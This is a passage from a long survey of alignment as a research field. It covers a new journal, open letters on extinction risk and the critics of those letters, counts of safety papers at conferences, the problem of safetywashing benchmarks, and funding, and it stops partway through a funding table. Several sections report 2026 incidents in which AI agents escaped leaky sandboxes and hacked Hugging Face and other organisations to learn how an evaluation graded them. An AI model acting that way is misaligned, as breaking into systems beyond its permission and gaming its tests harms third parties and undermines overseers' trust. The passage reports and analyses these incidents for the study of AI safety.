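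*The Alignment Journal* has a narrow scope. A paper's main claim should still be significant if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed. The editors want theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, including negative results. They will reject without review most papers on benchmarks and datasets, and on training techniques that lack a principled basis and rest mainly on performance. This would exclude much of the research that made alignment popular at conferences. The founders complain mainly that existing venues neglect theory, which is not evidence that those venues neglect alignment in general.

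Other organisers were already making room for alignment. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited papers by August 2025 for its 2026 conference, one of the largest in AI. The call, reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*, describes aligning the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems with human values as crucial, and lists reward modelling among the topics. A special track lets organisers recruit suitable reviewers without founding a new institution. The track also suggests that by 2025 authors no longer had to hide the word "alignment", at least at AAAI.

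The journal's senior editors include well-established researchers such as Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Andrew Saxe, who studies the theory of deep learning at University College London. However, safety funders are paying for the first year, and the founders concede that authors may be wary of a new venue. A doctoral student whose department counts NeurIPS papers would gain little from publishing in the journal. The student could try NeurIPS first, since the journal considers greatly expanded versions of conference papers, but it exists largely for papers that its founders expect conferences to reject.

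## Open letters, public objections and replies

Two open letters in 2023 gave researchers a way to speak publicly about a fear of human extinction that, by Krueger's account, they had only hinted at before. A third letter followed in 2025. Equally prominent researchers objected, mostly to the claims about extinction, and several of them accept alignment as a research topic.

### The three statements

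The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Nearly all machine learning researchers could therefore have continued their work unchanged.

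The Decoder reported that the signatories included Bengio, Russell, three DeepMind researchers and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. Andrew Ng called the proposed pause a terrible idea. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning, did not sign either. He was still at Google at the time. After resigning, he told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise the company publicly before he left.

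The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published the second statement in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hinton signed, as did Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories included researchers known for ordinary machine learning, such as Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented a widely used method of generating images. LeCun and Ng again did not sign and disagreed in public.

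The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for keeping its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) to one sentence. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text would help open up discussion. It would also create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too. If researchers had kept quiet because they wrongly believed that few of their peers shared their concern, a list of respected names was a sensible remedy.

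A short text also gives people fewer reasons to refuse. If a letter makes four claims and each researcher has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one, about 41% will accept all four, compared with 80% for a letter with one claim. FLI had already had to explain that some signatories of its much longer letter did not fully agree with it. The disadvantage is that people who signed the single sentence said nothing about how large the risk was, what would cause it or what anyone should do. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign without believing that any system would ever resist being switched off.

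FLI organised the third statement and released it on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. FLI later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The heads of three companies trying to build superintelligence, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed in 2023 but did not sign this statement.

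### What signatures can show

Nobody knows how many people saw each statement and chose not to sign it. If 300 machine learning professors sign a letter, they could be 75% of the 400 who saw it or 3% of 10,000. Those who didn't sign may have objected, been busy or never heard of the letter. Survey organisers, by contrast, know how many people they invited. The names also need checking, because FLI admitted that pranksters had added false signatures to the pause letter after it leaked early.

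In interviews and questionnaires soon after the pause letter, 37 experts who had signed it gave varied reasons for doing so. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to hurry regulators or correct the public's picture of AI. They shared the belief that companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the extinction statement, distinguishes between existential risk from a sudden AI takeover and existential risk from a gradual build-up of damage to institutions.

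Employers and colleagues can affect who signs. Hinton's case shows that a researcher may share a letter's concern and stay silent because of a job. Workplaces can also encourage signing. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the extinction statement was publicly agreeing with Hassabis, so they risked little and may even have improved their relations at work. An employee who signed the 2025 statement was calling for a ban on the company's central project, which is better evidence of conviction.

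Signatures are still enough to show that some serious researchers hold a view. After May 2023, nobody could reasonably claim that only people who didn't understand machine learning feared extinction.

### Whether current methods can lead to dangerous autonomy

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that present systems weren't clever enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He argued that outside mathematics and software development, these systems mostly reproduce knowledge people already have, and that they don't understand the physical world well enough. He also argued that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields. He thinks developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if proper safety standards are in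 place.

The limits of language models offer no reassurance about other kinds of AI, and LeCun himself wants a completely new kind of system that predicts what will happen next and can do things nobody trained it to do. His case that such systems would be safe rests on gradual progress and good standards.

LeCun's opponents dispute that progress will be gradual. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warn that automating AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, not that it impose a pause. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers had years to study each crash before the next generation of planes, and the same method would work for AI only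 with enough time between generations. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also a problem for his argument, because AI research consists largely of the two.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed".

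This explanation is close to Russell's point about getting exactly what you ask for. The agents hacked another company to find out how an evaluation graded them. LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have contained them, but the instructions still had consequences that OpenAI did not intend. How much such consequences matter depends on whether sandboxes can keep improving as fast as the agents do.

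### Whether AI reduces more risk than it creates

In 2023 Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, argued on Twitter that AI would be a key part of the answer to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want AI to progress faster. That December he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

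The argument works with Ng's estimate that the risk from AI is 1 in 10 million. Suppose other catastrophes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity this century and advanced AI would halve it. AI would then lower the risk by 1 in 2,000 over the century, and each six-month delay would give up about 1 in 400,000. That is 25 times what a pause could gain by removing all of the risk Ng estimates. But if the risk from AI is 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, the pause would be worthwhile if it removed even one 20,000th of that risk.

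The reply to Ng is mainly that his estimate of the risk, one in 10 million, is extremely confident. Someone who is 99.9% sure that Ng is right, but thinks the risk is 1% if he is wrong, should put the overall risk at about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times Ng's figure. The benefits Ng lists may be real, but people can have most of them a little later, while extinction can't be undone.

Ng also questions the motives behind the warnings. He told the Senate forum that large companies spread fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and in September 2026 he said the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and influence over regulation. LeCun, by contrast, calls warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". FLI's pause would have applied only to the largest developers, so it seems unlikely to have been meant to protect them from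 new entrants. Other proposals could still be self-interested, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models replied to the pause letter within days. They wrote that the harms of AI were already present and came from the actions of the people and companies deploying it, citing the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. In their view, the letter distracted from these harms with a fantasy about powerful digital minds. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold companies accountable.

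*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from the same year, describes how talk of an all-powerful machine might distract from present risks. According to the editorial, such talk encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

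FLI answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It named discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms it cared about, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. One person can hold both concerns, as many survey respondents do, but the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because compatible concerns can still compete for limited newspaper space and parliamentary hearings. They compete least when they lead to the same demand, such as an independent audit before release, which could check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

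The evidence for Nature's prediction about regulation is mixed. Marcus made a similar complaint in September 2026, that venture capitalists invest billions more every time somebody predicts the end of the world. But the warnings have also strengthened demands for rules. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which a company hoping to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want.

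### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against the extinction argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they mean people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

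Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong where people use AI, rather than in the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that information is in the attacker's other software. Training the model to refuse will therefore block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and browser warnings work whatever the model does. They expect such defences to help against misaligned systems too.

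Narayanan and Kapoor reject the classic story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, arguing that nobody would give such a system the power to do it. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect a system that takes orders too literally to fail early, because organisations normally test systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem" and say developers can use other AI to help look for it.

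*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay it criticises is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. They may, but the essay could still be right. A better reply, apart from the familiar doubt about whether tests predict later behaviour, is that extending trust gradually protects people only if the early stages are safe. The incidents of summer 2026 cast doubt on this assumption, since the agents attacked other companies while their developers were still testing them.

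Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. A speculative risk in this sense needn't be small. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers kept measuring until they had settled the question, so the comparison is a good argument for studying misalignment.

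### Positions after the agent incidents

Kapoor and Narayanan are the only critics discussed here who appear to have said that recent events changed their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they paid too little attention in their original essay to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They still reject the view that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

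They agree with LeCun that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think old security practices are enough, because the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. They also think the incidents support their view that dangerous abilities appear gradually, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence would not include agents that hid their traces well.

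LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. In a September interview, Ng repeated his 2023 view that warnings of extinction are "much more science fiction than science". Marcus has not announced a change of view either. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, he endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's criticism of a podcaster who had described the OpenAI agents as a series of secret civilisations. Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and thought this showed the need for much better testing and sandboxes.

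Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the idea that humanity might not survive the next five years. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile one would get from wanting to kill people to killing all of them. He lists the pause letter among the publicity successes of the "doomers", although he signed it himself in 2023. His signature did not mean that he thought extinction was imminent.

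People who already feared extinction had little room to become more worried. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely introduces interviews in which Hinton, Bengio and Russell explain why they are still worried. Axios reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put it above 10% within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger didn't present this as a new opinion, and as the leader of an alignment team he is not an outside researcher.

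### Critics of extinction claims who accept alignment

In Seoul, LeCun said that developers could fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. One way to do this is preference training, so his reassurance relied on an alignment method. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their original essay that they "are not against model alignment", and they credit it with making language models commercially usable and less harmful. They also call for research on designs that are less likely to exploit a badly specified goal, which is the same problem Russell describes.

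None of these researchers has to agree that alignment deserves more money. Narayanan and Kapoor now argue that extra investment would probably achieve more in control (restricting and monitoring agents whether or not their goals are sound) than in alignment. This is the closest any of them comes to objecting to alignment as a research topic, and it concerns priorities. It resembles the common survey answer that alignment is important but no more valuable to work on than other problems.

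Marcus is harsher about results, saying that none of the safety work the "doomers" have sponsored has produced a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". He grants, though, that there is a core problem. A critic who thinks nobody has solved it may want to fund different people or methods, or to spend much more.

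## Counts of safety papers at conferences and in the wider literature

At the main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Paper counts are the best evidence of how many people work on safety, because a conference paper takes months of work, unlike signing an open letter, although the counts don't show what the authors believe.

### The count at three conferences

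Both figures come from a 2026 project that classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability (including truthfulness and explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered work on misalignment and on the most advanced models. A paper on biased hiring software would belong under ethics, and one on how well a medical model estimates its own uncertainty would belong under reliability. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. The team published its instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper.

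| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML because the team published before NeurIPS 2026. The share of safety papers has been similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the figure much.

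The conferences' rapid growth accounts for little of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, the conferences would have had about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, so a few classification errors would greatly change the growth rate, and 2022 is a safer starting point. From 2022 to 2026, the share rose nearly ninefold.

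The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Authors submitted the 2024 papers between about September 2023 and May 2024, so they probably started most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Opinion had changed earlier. In the summer of 2022, 27% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, but only 1% of that year's papers were about safety. Part of this gap comes from the normal delay between taking up a topic and publishing on it. Researchers may also have lacked suitable systems to experiment on until capable chatbots became available.

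A second count, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), found almost the same trend. It classified 69,290 papers from ten venues: the same three conferences, AAAI, three conferences on natural language processing and three on AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes.

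Silva did check the labels, however, by having a model from a different family, Gemma 4, reread a sample of the papers. The two models' labels matched in 98% of cases (weighted to represent the whole collection) on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. In the 30 cases where they differed, one of the paper's authors judged Gemma correct 18 times, always because the first model had kept a paper it should have dropped. Silva had instructed the first model to keep doubtful papers, and a second, more careful reading removed 31% of the safety candidates, so a lenient classifier can evidently inflate the count a good deal. But the share of safety papers rose in the same pattern whether or not those papers were counted, so leniency doesn't explain the growth.

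### What the papers are about

Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences were about interpretability or alignment training, which includes preference training.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
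| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Safety of systems with several agents | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Seven other topics | 80 | 3% |

Someone who regards interpretability as ordinary science could reasonably exclude it, which would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2% (2,328 of 55,794 papers) to 3.0% (1,671). Safety's share would still have grown over time. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, so the other safety topics' share of all accepted papers rose about twentyfold, compared with thirteenfold for safety as a whole.

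The two counts differ on the early years. The conference team found that adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2022, while more than half of Silva's safety papers from 2020 were about interpretability. The likely cause is Silva's rule that an attack on a language model counts as safety but an attack on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability. Silva found 127 safety papers on adversarial robustness at ten venues, and the conference team found 298 at three. The second number includes 2026, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. So although the two totals are similar, they partly count different papers.

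Very few of the papers are about systems that deceive or resist their developers. Scheming and deception, control, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them) together account for 48 papers, fewer than one in a thousand of those accepted. Silva found that 28 of 2,182 papers covered control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and concluded that the catastrophic risks the field cites in making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

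Researchers may be concerned about catastrophe even when their papers don't focus on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended robustness research to academics while leaving out a full discussion of extinction, and a count by topic would not record their motive. Both counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on deception appears.

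Omitting workshops matters most for the early years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), the workshop accepted 35 papers, nearly four times as many as the conference team found in the main programmes of all three conferences that year. Some of the later growth may therefore be work that moved from workshops to the main programme. But only 5 of the 35 were about long-term safety or value alignment, and many of the rest would probably count as reliability under the 2026 classes.

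### Who wrote them

The conference team also searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It then used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve had one.

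The number of papers with a tie grew 30-fold, while the number without one went from 4 to 804. The growth in papers without a tie is the strongest sign that outside researchers joined in. Survey respondents can favour more safety research without doing any, and the interested researchers in Gates's follow-up had done nothing new after five months. The 804 papers, by contrast, are completed research, and they had to compete for a place with papers on every other subject in machine learning.

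Missed affiliations could weaken this evidence. The team looked only for names on its list, and only on the first page and in the first part of the acknowledgements. It estimated that it had missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the count from 150 to about 167. If half of the 2026 papers had a tie, that would be 477 papers, and the team would have missed 327 of them, or more than two thirds.

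Ties that never appear in print are harder to allow for. A doctoral student who spent a summer in a safety training programme and now publishes from a university address looks like an outsider, as does a researcher who forgets to acknowledge a safety grant. Outsiders can also be mistaken for insiders, because the list includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a large machine learning institute in Montreal, where many people have nothing to do with safety.

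It is also unclear from the totals how fast the share of papers with ties fell. Over the whole period, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a verified connection of some kind. Without 2026, the figure is roughly 450 of 1,350, or a third, which is twice the share in 2026. Either the share fell abruptly or the team used a stricter test for the yearly figures than for the total. Even if a third of the 2026 papers had a tie, more than 600 would have come from people without one.

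Among safety organisations, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Companies rank higher if any author's affiliation counts, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Their staff often helped with papers that people elsewhere led.

Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the most of any philanthropic funder, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 were only about 5% of the papers the team could read in full. Acknowledgements probably understate a funder's influence, since papers may not mention a grant that paid for a student's earlier training. They also can't show whether funding caused the growth.

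### Safety and ethics researchers

The newcomers probably came mostly from ordinary machine learning rather than AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, 97% were at the machine learning and language conferences, and 63 were at the three ethics conferences.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, labelling each author by the keywords in their papers. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field, and called this a schism. If the same authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within a single field.

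Specialists in safety and ethics are divided, but the 83.1% figure leaves out many researchers. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% were "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also gave separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), which are exactly consistent with the 83.1% if that figure excludes every collaboration with a mixed author. Their data on longer chains of co-authors also show a less stark division. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, but only 15.0% of pairs in which both worked on ethics, so ethics researchers are evidently also poorly connected to one another.

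Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 3,550 papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Since no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, they gathered most of their safety papers from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. This sample is good enough for comparing topics, but it can't show whether researchers from other fields took up safety work, because it was built from a list of people and laboratories already known for it.

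Silva's figures are also relevant to the objection that talk of catastrophe displaces work on present harms. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, even as safety papers came to outnumber them. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

Silva's main complaint is about whose harms safety researchers consider. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Silva's classification rules explain part of this gap, because they put most work on social bias under ethics. They don't explain all of it, because when Silva recorded the words that authors used for racial harm in papers of every class, only 3 of 254 papers that dealt with race used the vocabulary of safety.

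### Why ETO's estimate is 2%

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a much lower share for the literature as a whole. It estimates that about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, or about 45,000 articles, was on AI safety. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 312%, but the rest of AI research was growing too. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had earlier reported growth of 315% and a share of 2% for 2017 to 2022.

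This 2% and the 8.3% are for different years, so comparing them doesn't show that safety is four times as popular at the main conferences. From 2019 to 2023, the conference team found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%, which is less than half of ETO's share for almost the same period.

ETO's share is higher for those years largely because its broad definition includes subjects that the conference team put in other classes, such as explainability and social bias. But ETO is stricter about the type of article. It excludes research agendas and is less likely to count work on public policy or articles that rely on better benchmark scores as critical evidence of their value. It might leave out an ordinary conference paper on preference training for that last reason.

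No definition of AI safety is obviously right. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests that many safety researchers would agree, if asked, that their field is about preventing harm from AI in general, but that in practice they use a narrower definition. The conference count is closer to the narrower definition, and ETO's count is closer to the general one.

The denominators also differ greatly. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO's collection contains about 2.25 million AI articles for those six years, an average of 375,000 a year. Many of their authors use AI to study crops, X-rays or electricity demand and have little reason to write about alignment. The 999 safety papers of 2026 would be less than 0.3% of an average year in that collection. Safety could therefore make up a tenth of the papers at the main conferences without noticeably changing ETO's percentage.

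ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data to 2024. ETO now lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide in six years. Yearly American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370 over the same period. American researchers were already doing a lot of safety research by ETO's definition in 2019, so the rapid growth at the conferences was mostly in the narrower kind of safety research.

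### Whether authors relabelled existing work

A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts can easily mistake a change of vocabulary for a change of direction. Under Silva's rules, a researcher who altered images to fool a classifier in 2019 and wrote prompts to fool a chatbot in 2024 moved from reliability to safety, though her methods, motives and colleagues may not have changed. Such cases must account for some of the growth, because topics that involve attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

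*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how an established community of interpretability researchers, who studied the workings of language models, adopted the word "mechanistic", which a separate, newer community had used for itself. In its broadest sense, the word now covers the entire field of interpretability. Silva's rules include any interpretability work that gives general insight into how models reason, so a paper from the older community can count as safety research without using the word.

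Authors may also mention safety to make a paper sound important. *You should go to ML conferences* says that safety concerns are part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. Silva's second reading removed papers in which safety was only a side note, but it would have kept a paper that presented safety as an equal goal. Of the safety abstracts that remained, 37% named no harm. Many of those are presumably interpretability papers by people who want to know how networks work.

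Some people in the safety community are cynical about the newcomers' motives. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which its author considers insubstantial. The author, a former financial trader, believes that academics wrote the vast majority to build their reputations. That impression was based on about a month in the field, but academics do face pressure to publish. Even so, a student who runs a new experiment on deception to help her find a job has done alignment research, not just relabelled other work.

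### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

A more serious possibility is that some safety research improves the general abilities of AI and little else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and tests how far common benchmarks allow this.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into one capability score per model. This score was the weighted sum of test results that varied most between models (the first principal component), and it captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly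 always rank as safer.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
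| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and MT-Bench correlated with capability at least that strongly. People prefer answers from more capable models, so a developer can raise an "alignment" score by training a larger model. This casts some doubt on the 457 papers on alignment training. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, so work on those problems is hard to dismiss as relabeled capabilities research.

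Whether a measure of calibration also tracks accuracy can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Model A gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and model B gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A looks much better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score in language models, but only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

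Ren and most of his co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from within the field. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had helped create ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that did badly in it.

The study's correlations compare different models, so they don't show that half of safety papers are capabilities research. A researcher can instead apply a new method to one model and measure the change. If the model's truthfulness improves and its mathematics doesn't, the method has had a specific effect on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but argue that researchers tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. The problem could affect many papers, since 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count relied on automated measurements.

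Scalable oversight is their clearest example of a label whose meaning changed. They write that the topic had attracted effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but few other researchers, and that by 2024 people increasingly used the term for methods of making models better at mathematics. Some of the 164 conference papers on scalable oversight may be about such methods.

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to funders. These are plausible, but the study measured benchmarks, not motives, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

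Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the growth at conferences. Even if half of the 2026 safety papers were relabelled and all nine from 2019 were genuine, the share would have risen from 0.3% to 4.2%. Relabelling would itself also be a response to alignment. In 2022, when Hendrycks and Woodside called "safety" a generally toxic word, authors had a reason to keep it out of their abstracts, so the early counts may be too low. If authors were adding the word to ordinary papers two years later, they presumably expected reviewers or funders to like it.

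## How much money went to alignment research, and from whom

Funding for AI safety has recently grown even faster than the number of safety papers. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and supporting new researchers) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. No other funder gives nearly as much, but the total for the whole field is much harder to determine.

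Funding is hard to total partly because the same money can appear as a promise, a grant or an expense. Suppose a foundation announces a $40 million call for proposals in January 2025 and awards a professor $900,000 that September, and she hires her first student in 2026. A list of announcements would include $40 million for 2025, a grants database would include $900,000, and her university's accounts would show no spending until 2026. Funders publish their promises and many of their grants, but hardly anyone publishes what recipients have spent.

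The table lists the main figures. The 2022 and 2023 figures come mostly from analyses of funders' public grant databases, and later figures come mostly from announcements. Some rows overlap, so the figures can't be added up to get a total.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million | Granted, not all paid | AI safety projects |
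| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | Granted | AI safety, including policy |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | Granted | AI safety, including policy |
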